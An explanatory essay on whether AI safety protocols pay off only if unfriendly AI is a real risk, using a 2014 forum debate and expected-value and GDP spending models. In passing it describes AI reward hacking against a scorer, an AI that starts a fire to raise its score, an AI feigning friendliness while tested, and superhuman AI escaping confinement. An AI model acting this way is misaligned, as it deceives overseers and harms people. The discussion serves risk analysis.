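# Whether AI safety protocols are worthwhile only if there is a real risk of unfriendly AI

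## The question and its background

A safety protocol for artificial intelligence (AI) is any rule, test, safeguard or procedure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. AI companies and governments now use many of them. They take money and time, and sometimes mean giving up features that customers would have liked. People disagree about how much of this effort makes sense, partly because they disagree about whether advanced AI could ever turn against human interests.

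The question is whether AI safety protocols are worthwhile only if there is a real risk of unfriendly AI, meaning a highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human interests. One participant in a 2014 online exchange answered yes, and this report calls that answer the precondition claim. Fire drills raise the same question. An office that empties its building twice a year loses half an hour's work each time, and the building may stand for a century without burning. If the staff knew for certain that it could not burn, most of them would want to drop the drill. But they have only a rough idea of how often buildings like theirs catch fire, and they may disagree about it. The practice also helps them leave quickly in other emergencies, such as a gas leak. The risk from AI is harder to estimate because nobody has a record of past cases to show how often such a thing happens.

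### The terms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, coined the phrase "friendly AI" for a superintelligent agent that reliably puts human values into effect. Unfriendly AI is the opposite. A polite chatbot could be either friendly or unfriendly in this sense. An AI can be unfriendly without malice. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a machine with no feelings about people could still destroy them, because they are made of matter it could use for something else. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the researcher Katja Grace (2022), gives the example of an advanced system whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might profit the company for some time while it gathered influence, and then pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. People now usually write "misaligned superintelligence" instead of "unfriendly AI".

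Misalignment is a broader term than unfriendly AI. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, even if it isn't especially capable and doesn't threaten anyone's survival. For example, developers often train a language model (a program that produces text) against a second model that scores how helpful each answer is. If they train it for long enough, the language model learns to exploit flaws in the scorer, so its scores rise while its work on the intended task gets worse.

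Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because it only plays chess. A system that outdid the leading people in mathematics, law, engineering and negotiation would be a much better candidate.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Examples include an asteroid strike that leaves no survivors and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed millions would not qualify if civilisation recovered.

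The last two terms come from the theory of probability and decision. A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, given what they know. Someone who looks at the clouds and thinks rain as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain; a neighbour who has read the forecast may have a credence of 0.8 about the same afternoon, and neither need be making a mistake. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value is

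0.5 × £10 + 0.5 × (−£4) = £3.

The £3 is the average amount the bet would bring in per toss over a long run of tosses, though no single toss yields £3. This average lets someone compare the bet with other uses of the money before the coin lands.

### What counts as a safety protocol

AI safety covers accidents and deliberate misuse as well as loss of control over a system. The protocols in use in 2026 fall into roughly seven kinds.

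- Testing for dangerous capabilities. Before release, the developer or an outside assessor measures whether a model could, for instance, help someone attack computer networks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, grades its models against thresholds of danger, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra: "Critical" for cybersecurity, "High" for biology and chemistry, and "High" for AI self-improvement.
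- Training for intended behaviour. The developer adjusts the model until it acts as intended, often by rewarding answers that human raters judge helpful and honest.
- Monitoring. People, or other AI systems, watch what a model does in use and step in when something looks wrong.
- Restricting access. A developer keeps the riskiest functions for users it has vetted, or cuts off accounts whose activity suggests misuse.
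- Securing model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that fix how a model behaves. A thief with a copy could run the model without the developer's safeguards.
- Reporting incidents. A company tells a regulator, its competitors or the public when a system has caused harm or come close to it. Representatives of 20 countries and the EU called for such reports in a declaration of September 2026, which has no legal force and which neither the United States nor China signed.
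- Pausing development. A company stops or slows work on more capable models, for a fixed time or until its safeguards catch up.

Pausing AI development divides opinion more sharply than most other AI safety protocols. In 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown among the companies that build the most capable systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and US President Donald Trump disagreed with it.

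These measures differ greatly in how much they burden a company. An incident report takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment, whereas a long pause could make a company lose its place in the market. Safety research also takes skilled people away from other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) records that the working weeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, partly through new hires and partly because existing staff moved over. The growth picked up after the company responded to a July incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face.

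### The case for the risk, and the sceptics' replies

Most versions of the case for a risk from unfriendly AI run through three steps, and each has drawn a reply.

People will build systems more capable than any human, and these systems will pursue goals. Such systems have commercial appeal because a machine that works out for itself how to reach an objective saves its owner the planning. Some critics doubt that such systems are coming, and the roboticist Alan Winfield once compared the difficulty of human-level AI with that of faster-than-light travel. Grace objects on different grounds, arguing that a system could tidy a house or run a social media account through a vast set of trained reflexes, without searching for new ways to get its result. If single-minded maximisers are hard to handle safely, buyers have a reason to prefer less single-minded systems.

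Those who expect unfriendly AI argue that a powerful system's goals will differ badly from ours. Nobody knows how to give such a system a specific goal, and almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire resources that people want. Sceptics reply that the danger depends on the size of the difference. Human beings also differ in their values, and a system that learns from enough examples may come close to the intended goal, much as image generators seldom leave the nose off a face. Grace grants an exception for a system that understands its situation and feigns the intended goal until it is free to act. Some philosophers go further and hold that any truly rational agent would be benevolent.

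Once unfriendly AI systems exist, people will be unable to correct them. The systems might improve themselves very quickly, or accumulate money and influence over years until humans no longer decide much. A sceptic can reply that ill-disposed people mostly behave tolerably because society gives them reasons to, and that the same incentives might restrain many AI systems. Grace, who describes this effect of incentives, thinks it is probably weaker for more capable creatures.

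### What AI systems could do in late 2026

The phrase "unfriendly AI" developed in discussions of imagined machines, but the protocols listed above already apply to agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, without a person approving each step. People disagree about how capable these agents are, and the evidence from November 2026 is mixed.

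OpenAI published figures that month on its own researchers' use of agents. From March to October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI says humans remain central to the work.

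Results look weaker under stricter standards. A common measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and on its original set of tasks the horizon of the best models doubled about every four months. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared that trend with data from inside two companies. At 80% reliability, he found horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Naam does not dispute that the systems are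 impressive, but he argues that tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong are a poor guide to ordinary, messy work.

METR has been moving its own tests in that direction. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. At the research institute Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models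 on the institute's own work, and none met its standard for employees.

People were most alarmed by a finding about the use of AI to build more AI. On 5 November, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported that the benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, but called this estimate uncertain. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis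 Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help, but saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express.

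## What the argument has to assume

### The 2014 exchange

The precondition claim comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. The comments are on *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, which a user called Punoxysm posted on 7 March 2014. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can. Punoxysm expected that a large, well-funded project might build one before anybody knew how to make it safe. Punoxysm suggested that, until someone knew how, the project should keep the system cut off from the outside world, limit and monitor the resources it uses, and study it in controlled experiments.

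One critic in the discussion thought these protocols were far too weak. The critic argued that the only feasible way to reach human-level AGI, apart from copying a human brain into a computer, was probably to start with a less intelligent system that could improve itself. Such a system might pass the human level too fast for anyone to stop it. After that, no confinement would make it safe, because people cannot foresee everything a superhuman mind might try.

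A second participant, the sceptic, could not believe that anyone was confident enough to say this. The sceptic wrote that people struggle to tell whether vitamin D is good for them, yet some claim to know how an AGI would behave. The critic answered that low confidence calls for stronger safety requirements. The critic asked whether anyone should build a particle accelerator of unprecedented power if some experts expected it to create a black hole that would destroy the Earth, other experts disagreed, and everyone admitted that physics at those energies was poorly understood.

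The sceptic said no. The builders should first be confident enough that the expected benefits outweigh the risks, although the sceptic had "no idea where to draw the line". The sceptic thought unfriendly AI was too improbable, and the evidence for it too "brittle", to deserve anyone's limited attention. The critic replied that this was a very confident claim from someone who had just called such confidence impossible. The critic added that the discussion had begun with an objection to Punoxysm's protocols, and that if there is no risk of unfriendly AI, "the safety protocols are pointless".

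The person who made the precondition claim believed in the risk. The remark seems to have been meant to keep the sceptic on the subject, since someone who thinks there is no danger has no reason to defend the protocols against the charge that they are too weak. That is a fair point about protocols that Punoxysm had designed for a dangerous AGI, but it is much harder to defend as a claim about AI safety protocols in general.

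### The argument in steps

The critic gave no argument for the claim, perhaps because it looked obvious. Written out in full, the reasoning behind it would have to be something like this:

1. A safety protocol is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed its costs.
2. The only benefit of a safety protocol is that it prevents harm from unfriendly AI.
3. If there is no risk of unfriendly AI, that benefit is zero.
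4. Every safety protocol costs something.
5. Therefore, if there is no risk of unfriendly AI, no safety protocol is worthwhile.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the four premises. If there is no risk, premises 2 and 3 together imply that a protocol's total benefit is zero, and premise 4 implies that its cost is greater than zero. The cost then exceeds the benefit, so by premise 1 the protocol is not worthwhile.

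Some people may object to premise 1 because they think a laboratory owes certain precautions to the people it endangers, whatever the precautions cost, just as a restaurant owes its customers a clean kitchen. But this objection does little to weaken the precondition claim, since a laboratory that endangers nobody would owe no one precautions on those grounds.

Premise 4 has exceptions, and one participant in the thread came close to describing them. This participant argued that engineers get much of their safety by leaving things out. A nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb, chiefly because it lacks parts that a bomb needs. Similarly, an AI without certain general abilities might be much safer and much easier to build. A rule to leave those abilities out would then save money, and a laboratory could sensibly follow it even if unfriendly AI were impossible. The exception is probably narrow,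 because customers often want the abilities that make a system risky, and a developer who omits them loses sales.

The argument goes wrong mainly at premise 2, because AI systems can do harm without being superintelligent. One participant in the thread imagined a crude AI that had learned to raise its own score and did so by switching off the cooling fans, which set fire to the laboratory. Such a system is misaligned, since nobody wanted the fire, but it could not take over the world. A rule that kept it away from the cooling equipment would still be well worthwhile. Even Punoxysm's imagined 2040 includes an ordinary reason for caution. The AGI project there treats safety as critical especially because a self-modifying computer virus has recently thrown the markets into chaos. A later comment added that a government project would guard its source code closely in any case, to stop others from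 copying it.

Premise 2 is also too strong. If protocols are worthwhile only when there is a real risk of unfriendly AI, then any worthwhile protocol proves that the risk exists. Suppose a company spends £200,000 a year on monitoring its AI systems, and the monitoring catches ordinary software faults that would have cost £300,000 to fix. The monitoring was worthwhile, so premise 2 implies that there is a real risk of unfriendly AI, but savings on ordinary repairs do not show that.

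A defender of the claim could narrow it to say that a protocol that serves only to stop unfriendly AI is worthwhile only if there is a risk of unfriendly AI. This version is true, or very nearly so, but it is also close to trivial. Its importance depends on how many protocols have only that use. Testing a model's ability to attack computer networks and protecting its weights from theft clearly have other uses.

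### Three meanings of "there is no risk"

Even the narrower version is unclear without a definition of "no risk." The phrase can mean that the harm will not happen, that it could not happen, or that it is too improbable to bother about. People easily shift between these meanings, and the claim is much more plausible under some than others.

If "no risk" means only that the harm will never happen, the precondition claim is false. Suppose a family buys a fire extinguisher for £30, and their kitchen doesn't catch fire in the next twenty years. They never needed the extinguisher, but they were right to buy it, because they could not have known that there would be no fire.

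If "no risk" meant that no harm occurs, every perfectly successful protocol would also count as pointless, because a harm may fail to happen precisely because somebody prevented it. When a guard turns a burglar away at the gate, nothing gets stolen, but the owner doesn't conclude that the guard was a waste of money. In a statement on unfriendly AI published by the economics website Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky wrote that people might deliberately and successfully keep AI systems from gaining capability very rapidly, even though the systems would still have had a way to do it.

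Now suppose that "no risk" means the harm could not happen, perhaps because no machine can ever have the intelligence required. Then a protocol that serves only to stop unfriendly AI prevents nothing, and the precondition claim is true of it. The critic also took this kind of view, writing that if people cannot design a human-level AGI, the whole discussion of safety protocols is irrelevant, except perhaps for experiments with copied brains.

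But then the claim can't help anyone decide what to do. Consider a bomb disposal officer approaching an abandoned suitcase. It contains only clothes, so it could not explode, and her protective suit will prevent no injury. She should still wear the suit, because she can't see inside the case. She can't follow the advice "wear the suit only if the case could explode" until she has opened it. AI developers are in a similar position. Even if unfriendly AI is impossible, nobody has shown that yet, and they have to choose their safeguards before anyone does.

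Researchers sometimes rule out a danger. The thread mentions the fear that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere and the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a dangerous black hole. One participant observed that scientists had ruled out both in theory before anyone ran the experiment. Another replied that they had done so with some chance of error, and only once they had working designs and results from smaller experiments. Nobody in 2014 had a working design for an AGI. The two cases also count against premise 2. Checking whether a test will ignite the atmosphere is itself a safety protocol, and it is valuable even when the answer is no, because people then know they can go ahead.

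Sceptics about unfriendly AI seldom say that it is impossible. One sceptic, replying to Yudkowsky on Econlib, saw no reason to find his scenarios plausible and would be grateful just to have self-driving cars within ten years. But the sceptic granted that there is literally a "possibility" of these scenarios whatever happens, and asked Yudkowsky for an unconditional probability with a time frame.

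The request is reasonable, because "possibility" can refer to a very wide range of probabilities. Yudkowsky had written that, under scenarios that seemed more plausible than not, there was the possibility of AI systems gaining capability very rapidly. Suppose, with invented figures, that those scenarios have a probability of 60%. If rapid gains have a 20% chance within them, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. If the chance is one in 10,000, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.006%. Both figures fit his wording, though one is 2,000 times the other. The time frame also matters, since a 12% chance over the next decade would justify a different response from the same chance over five centuries.

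The remaining meaning, which the 2014 sceptic had in mind, is that our credence in the harm is negligible. Premise 3 is then false, because a very small probability of preventing a very large harm is still a small benefit. To repair the argument, a defender has to claim that every protocol costs more than this small benefit. That is a much bolder claim than premise 4, which was only that every protocol costs something.

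It is also unlikely to hold for all protocols. An incident report is far less burdensome than a long pause in development, so someone with a very low credence in unfriendly AI might reasonably reject the pause and accept the report. The precondition claim therefore becomes a claim about a threshold. A protocol that serves only to stop unfriendly AI is worthwhile only if the credence exceeds that protocol's break-even probability, the point at which its expected benefit equals its burden. The sceptic was already thinking this way when he or she agreed that the accelerator passed a threshold but denied that unfriendly AI did. The two participants then argued about a separate problem, whether weak evidence should change the calculation.

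Much of the precondition claim's appeal probably comes from confusing the last two meanings. The claim sounds undeniable because it brings to mind an impossible danger. But sceptics usually argue only that the danger is improbable, which doesn't imply that precautions are useless.

### The dilemma

The critic said that safety protocols are pointless if there is no risk of unfriendly AI, and separately that they will fail against a superhuman AI that wants to get past them. Together, these remarks imply that a laboratory would gain nothing from the protocols in either case.

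*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an earlier LessWrong post by Joshua Fox with Kaj Sotala from January 2013, contains a similar all-or-nothing argument. It considers whether Yudkowsky, who had helped to found the Singularity Institute (SI), a research organisation, might believe that an AGI built from heuristics, or rules of thumb, is certain to end badly, and that an explosive rise in intelligence would almost certainly follow soon after the first AGI. Then only an AGI with a mathematically designed guarantee of friendliness would do. Researchers would have to attempt one even if they had little chance of finishing first, because any other approach would leave everyone dead. Partial safeguards would then be worthless, but this conclusion depends on both assumptions, and both are very strong.

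The half of the dilemma about superhuman AI is weaker than it looks. The critic argued that a superhuman AI could try an enormous number of things, so people could not guarantee that none of them would work. That doesn't mean a safeguard would certainly fail. One that fails seven times out of ten still prevents three disasters out of ten, which would be very valuable if each disaster were large. Punoxysm thought confinement would at least slow down even an extremely persuasive and intelligent system. The sceptic added that a hostile AI would depend at first on power stations and factories that people run, so it would risk its own survival by attacking them.

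The critic pointed out that the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl power plant were also large, well-funded efforts that ended in fatal mistakes. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises perfect safety, but not to do without safeguards, since having fewer of them probably wouldn't have made Chernobyl safer. Still, the critic may be right that safeguards which rely on human foresight would do very little against a mind that outthinks people at everything. Nobody has been able to test this, because no such mind exists.

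### Systems that are dangerous but manageable

The dilemma also leaves out the many cases between a world without risk and a world with a superhuman opponent, in which an AI could do serious harm but is still weak enough for people to control. Punoxysm expected several years in which all AGIs would be of this kind.

The post gives two main reasons. The first is that developers can directly restrict two things an AI would need to improve itself explosively, which are the ability to change its own code and resources such as time, data and hardware. The second is that the AI would also need enough intelligence to use them well, and early versions of a technology are usually slow, fragile and poor compared with what the same approach achieves later. Punoxysm therefore expected the first AGI to resemble the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, more than Trinity, the first test of an atomic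 bomb. It would be a recognisable breakthrough, but people could manage it with proper care and use the weaker systems to learn how to make stronger ones safe.

Bieger and colleagues (2015) later took a similar view of how AGI would begin. They thought it would most likely follow Alan Turing's suggestion of a "child AI", which starts with relatively little knowledge and learns quickly in a suitable environment. They argued that observing concrete designs of this kind would help research on safety as well as capability.

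The critic doubted that the period of manageable systems would last long enough to be useful. If developers often froze a self-improving system to examine it, they would not reach human-like intelligence in a reasonable time, but if they rarely froze it, they would miss the moment it became superhuman. Another participant worried that an AI that knew it was being tested, and knew what people wanted, could behave well until they released it.

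A defender of the post replied that this required an AI that already understood people very well, so the leap in intelligence would have to happen unnoticed during the tests. The objector convincingly answered that a program can come to look friendly without understanding its developers deeply. If they keep the programs they like and shut down the rest, a program can try things at random and repeat what works. This makes testing less reliable as evidence of good intentions, but developers can still learn from testing what a system can do, and they can decide in advance never to release the version they experiment on.

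So far, events have gone more as Punoxysm expected. The AI agents of late 2026 can cause harm, but none is the superhuman mind that the critic feared. A sudden rise to that level could still come later, but by then protocols will have applied for several years to systems that could do harm but could also be stopped.

Punoxysm did not want the case for protocols to depend entirely on this forecast, and asked readers who rejected it to consider the virtues of redundancy. A reply in the thread made the same point: "Redundant safety measures are good practice." If two safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, both fail together only one time in a hundred. If whatever defeats one always defeats the other, the second adds nothing. An intelligent opponent makes it more likely that both fail together, because it can look for a weakness they share.

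Another participant defended redundancy by pointing to the history of engineering. A design that is "provably safe" on paper often fails because the theory left something out, so engineers experiment carefully and then add backups. People learned to live with electricity, aeroplanes and nuclear power this way. Someone objected that humanity can survive a car crash but might not survive an AI failure. If that is right, learning by trial and error is more dangerous with AI than with cars, and backups are more important.

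Redundancy addresses the worry that any single safeguard might fail, but not the objection that there is nothing to guard against. To answer that objection, a defender of safety protocols has to argue that they prevent harms other than those from unfriendly AI, or that it is hard to know that unfriendly AI poses no risk.

### Why the risk alone is not enough

Even if the precondition claim were true, it would make the risk only a necessary condition for protocols to be worthwhile, not a sufficient one. It would mean that protocols cannot be worthwhile without the risk, but not that the risk is enough to make them worthwhile. Similarly, a houseplant needs water to live, but a watered plant will still die in a dark cupboard.

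A real risk is not enough to make a protocol worthwhile. The critic believed in the risk but still rejected Punoxysm's protocols because he or she thought they would not work. A protocol can also work but cost too much. If a measure costs £10 million and reduces expected losses by £2 million, a laboratory should turn it down however real the danger is. Some measures may even do harm. One participant warned that planning against a single vivid scenario, like those in films, takes resources away from safety in general.

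People who think unfriendly AI is a real risk can consistently reject a particular protocol, and sceptics can support the same protocol because it prevents ordinary accidents. Someone who has shown that the risk is real still has to show how much of it a given protocol would remove and what drawbacks the protocol would have.

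## How the size of the risk sets the worth of a safety measure

A safety measure is worth its cost when

(reduction in probability) × (loss avoided) + (side benefit) > cost.

The reduction in probability is how far the measure lowers the chance of the harm. The loss avoided is how much would be lost if the harm happened, and the side benefit is what the measure yields even if the harm was never possible. Suppose a firm would lose £1 billion if one of its AI systems got out of control, and a £2 million monitoring system would prevent one such loss in ten. If the firm thinks the loss has a 5% chance of happening, monitoring lowers that chance to 4.5%. That reduction is worth £5 million, so the firm should buy the system. If the chance is only 1%, the system is worth £1 million and the firm should not buy it. The break-even probability is 2%. If the system also saves £1 million on ordinary repairs,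 the reduction in risk has to cover only the other £1 million, and the break-even probability falls to 1%.

The rule uses the reduction in the risk, not the risk itself. A measure that lowers a 20% risk to 19.9% does less good than one that lowers a 1% risk to 0.5%. The size of the risk still matters, because no measure can remove more risk than there is, and many measures remove a roughly constant share of it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, simulated an AI laboratory that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. When the chance of catastrophe started at 75%, the programme cut it by 24 percentage points, to 51%. When it started at 25%, the same programme cut it by 11 points, to 14%. Gan assumed the starting figures and the effect of the research, so these results aren't forecasts, but they illustrate how the same programme can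 do more good when the risk is larger.

### Jones's spending model

The economist Charles Jones applied this kind of reasoning to a whole country in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The paper covers both people who use AI to do enormous harm, for example by designing a lethal virus, and a superintelligent AI that does the harm itself. Someone who dismissed the risk of unfriendly AI could still worry about people misusing AI.

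Jones begins by comparing the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so similar spending might make sense. But the comparison only covers the size of the risks. Staying at home clearly reduced infections, while nobody knows how much safety a dollar spent on AI would buy, and Jones accepts that whether similar spending makes sense depends on this.

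He then turns to the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at around $10 million. The figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower that risk by one in 10,000, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At this rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that amount is roughly 5% of GDP a year.

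The model itself has a typical person who divides an income y between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. Consumption is enjoyable now. Safety spending makes it more likely that the person survives a single moment of danger, which comes at the end of a period of T years, and goes on to enjoy the rest of life, which has value V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − d(x)) × V,

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, d(x) is the risk of extinction that remains after spending x, and V already includes a discount for the wait.

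Jones assumes that the risk responds to spending like this:

d(x) = (1 − f)d0 + f d0 exp(−aNx).

Here d0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, f is the share of that risk that spending could remove, N is the number of people, and a measures how well spending works. The term exp(−aNx) equals 1 when spending is zero and shrinks towards 0 as spending grows. The risk therefore starts at d0 and falls towards (1 − f)d0, with each extra dollar removing less of it than the dollar before.

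The best level of spending satisfies what economists call a first-order condition:

u′(c) = −d′(x) × V.

The left side is the satisfaction the person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. While the right side is larger, the person should keep spending on safety. As this spending rises, the person has less left to consume and misses each dollar more, while each extra dollar buys less safety, so eventually the two sides become equal. If the right side is smaller even for the first dollar, the best amount to spend on safety is zero.

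Jones rearranges the condition to get a quick estimate. Spending as a fraction of consumption equals the elasticity of the risk (the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%) times the risk times the value of life in years of consumption. He cautiously guesses 0.01 for the elasticity and 1% for the risk. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at the American average of $56,000 a year. Since 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, he concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

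For the full model he chooses these baseline values:

- The risk without any spending, d0, is 1%.
- Money could remove half of it, so f is 0.5.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Over a ten-year period this makes aN equal to 6.93.
- The value of life, V, is about 120 years of consumption. It is lower than 180 because a person of 40 will be ten years older when the danger comes, and because Jones discounts the future by 1% a year.
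- A person whose consumption halves cares four times as much about an extra dollar.

With these values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level is 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%, and 23.2% if it starts at 2%. Jones also changed the other assumptions one at a time, and the best level never fell below 5.9%, the result when spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. If the danger is 20 years away, the best level is 10.2% a year, because people have longer to pay for protection.

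He then ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was best in about 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in about 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

According to Jones, spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In his baseline, either a risk of 0.1% or spending that works only a fifth as well as he assumes would be enough to make zero the best amount. He doesn't think either is a reason to do little now. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes him as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and puts it at more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

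All these figures count only people who are already alive. Jones also tries adding one future generation the size of the present population, valuing each new life at twice the remaining life of an average American today. This triples what is at stake and raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

### A problem with the units

Jones's percentages are almost certainly too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000, which is more than the benefit is worth. The spending lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000, by the calculation in Jones's introduction.

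The cause seems to be a mismatch between years and periods. In the model, people pay x in each of the ten years, but Jones measures the value of their lives in single years of consumption, so he counts the cost once when people pay it ten times. His rough argument avoids this problem by dividing the $100,000 by the number of years. The mismatch is easiest to see in his slides from August 2025, where he states that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs about $85,000 per person.

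A result from computer security also suggests that something is wrong with Jones's figure of 15.8% a year. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains this result and applies it to the control of AI agents. The expected loss in Jones's baseline is 1% of 120 years of consumption, or 1.2 years. The limit is then about 0.44 years, or 4.4% a year for a decade. Jones's 15.8% a year adds up to 1.58 years over the decade, which is more than the whole expected loss.

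Putting cost and benefit in the same units lowers the results sharply. The quick estimate falls from 1.8% to 0.18% for a ten-year period. The best level of spending in the baseline falls to zero, and a rough recalculation with Jones's random ranges gives zero in more than four runs out of five. Spending is worthwhile again if the risk is larger or more lives count. The best level is about 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk, and about 2.5% at a 1% risk if the future generation is included.

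Under some people's assumptions, the corrected model still supports very large programmes. But with no weight on future generations, a 1% risk is not enough in the model to justify spending several per cent of GDP, unless spending reduces the risk considerably more effectively than Jones assumed.

### The break-even probability

The same equation shows how large the risk must be before any spending makes sense. At zero spending, each unit of x reduces the risk by aN × f × d0. Multiplying by V gives the benefit in years of consumption. A unit of x means giving up everything for T years, so it costs T years of consumption. The two are equal when

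d0 = T ÷ (aN × f × V).

With Jones's baseline values, the break-even probability is 10 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 120), or about 2.4% over the decade. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 10% of the removable risk instead of half, aN falls to 1.05 and the break-even probability rises to about 16%. Jones doesn't report these thresholds. They are calculated from his equation with T added to make the units match. The printed equation omits T and gives 0.24% and 1.6%.

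If the threshold were 0.24%, a sceptic who put the risk at 1% and a believer who put it at 5% would both support a national programme, so they could stop arguing about the probability. At a threshold of 2.4%, only the believer supports the programme.

Many measures also do some good whether or not the danger is real. Let b be the side benefit of each dollar. A dollar of spending then really costs only 1 − b dollars, and the break-even probability becomes

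d0 = (1 − b) × T ÷ (aN × f × V).

| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 50% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0 |
| 10% | 16% | 8% | 0 |

If each dollar spent on a safety measure brings back 50 cents, the threshold halves. If it brings back a full dollar, the threshold is zero, because the measure pays for itself even if there is no risk. The precondition claim is then false for that measure. Its effectiveness against the catastrophe, which is the number people know least about, also no longer affects whether it is worthwhile.

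The side benefit, b, is easy to overstate. If a £300,000 monitoring system catches faults that ordinary software tests would have caught for £30,000, its side benefit is £30,000, because the firm could have got the same result for that price. Anyone defending an expensive safeguard by its side benefits has to compare it with the cheapest other way of getting them. The result of that comparison varies from one AI safeguard to another.

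### Counting only people alive today

Some advocates of spending more to reduce existential risk appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think democratic governments should not use this argument. Many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The argument could also require a government to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies that made extinction even slightly less likely, which voters would not accept.

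Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. They propose measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people at about 1.85% in the next decade. They claim that their measures would lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points.

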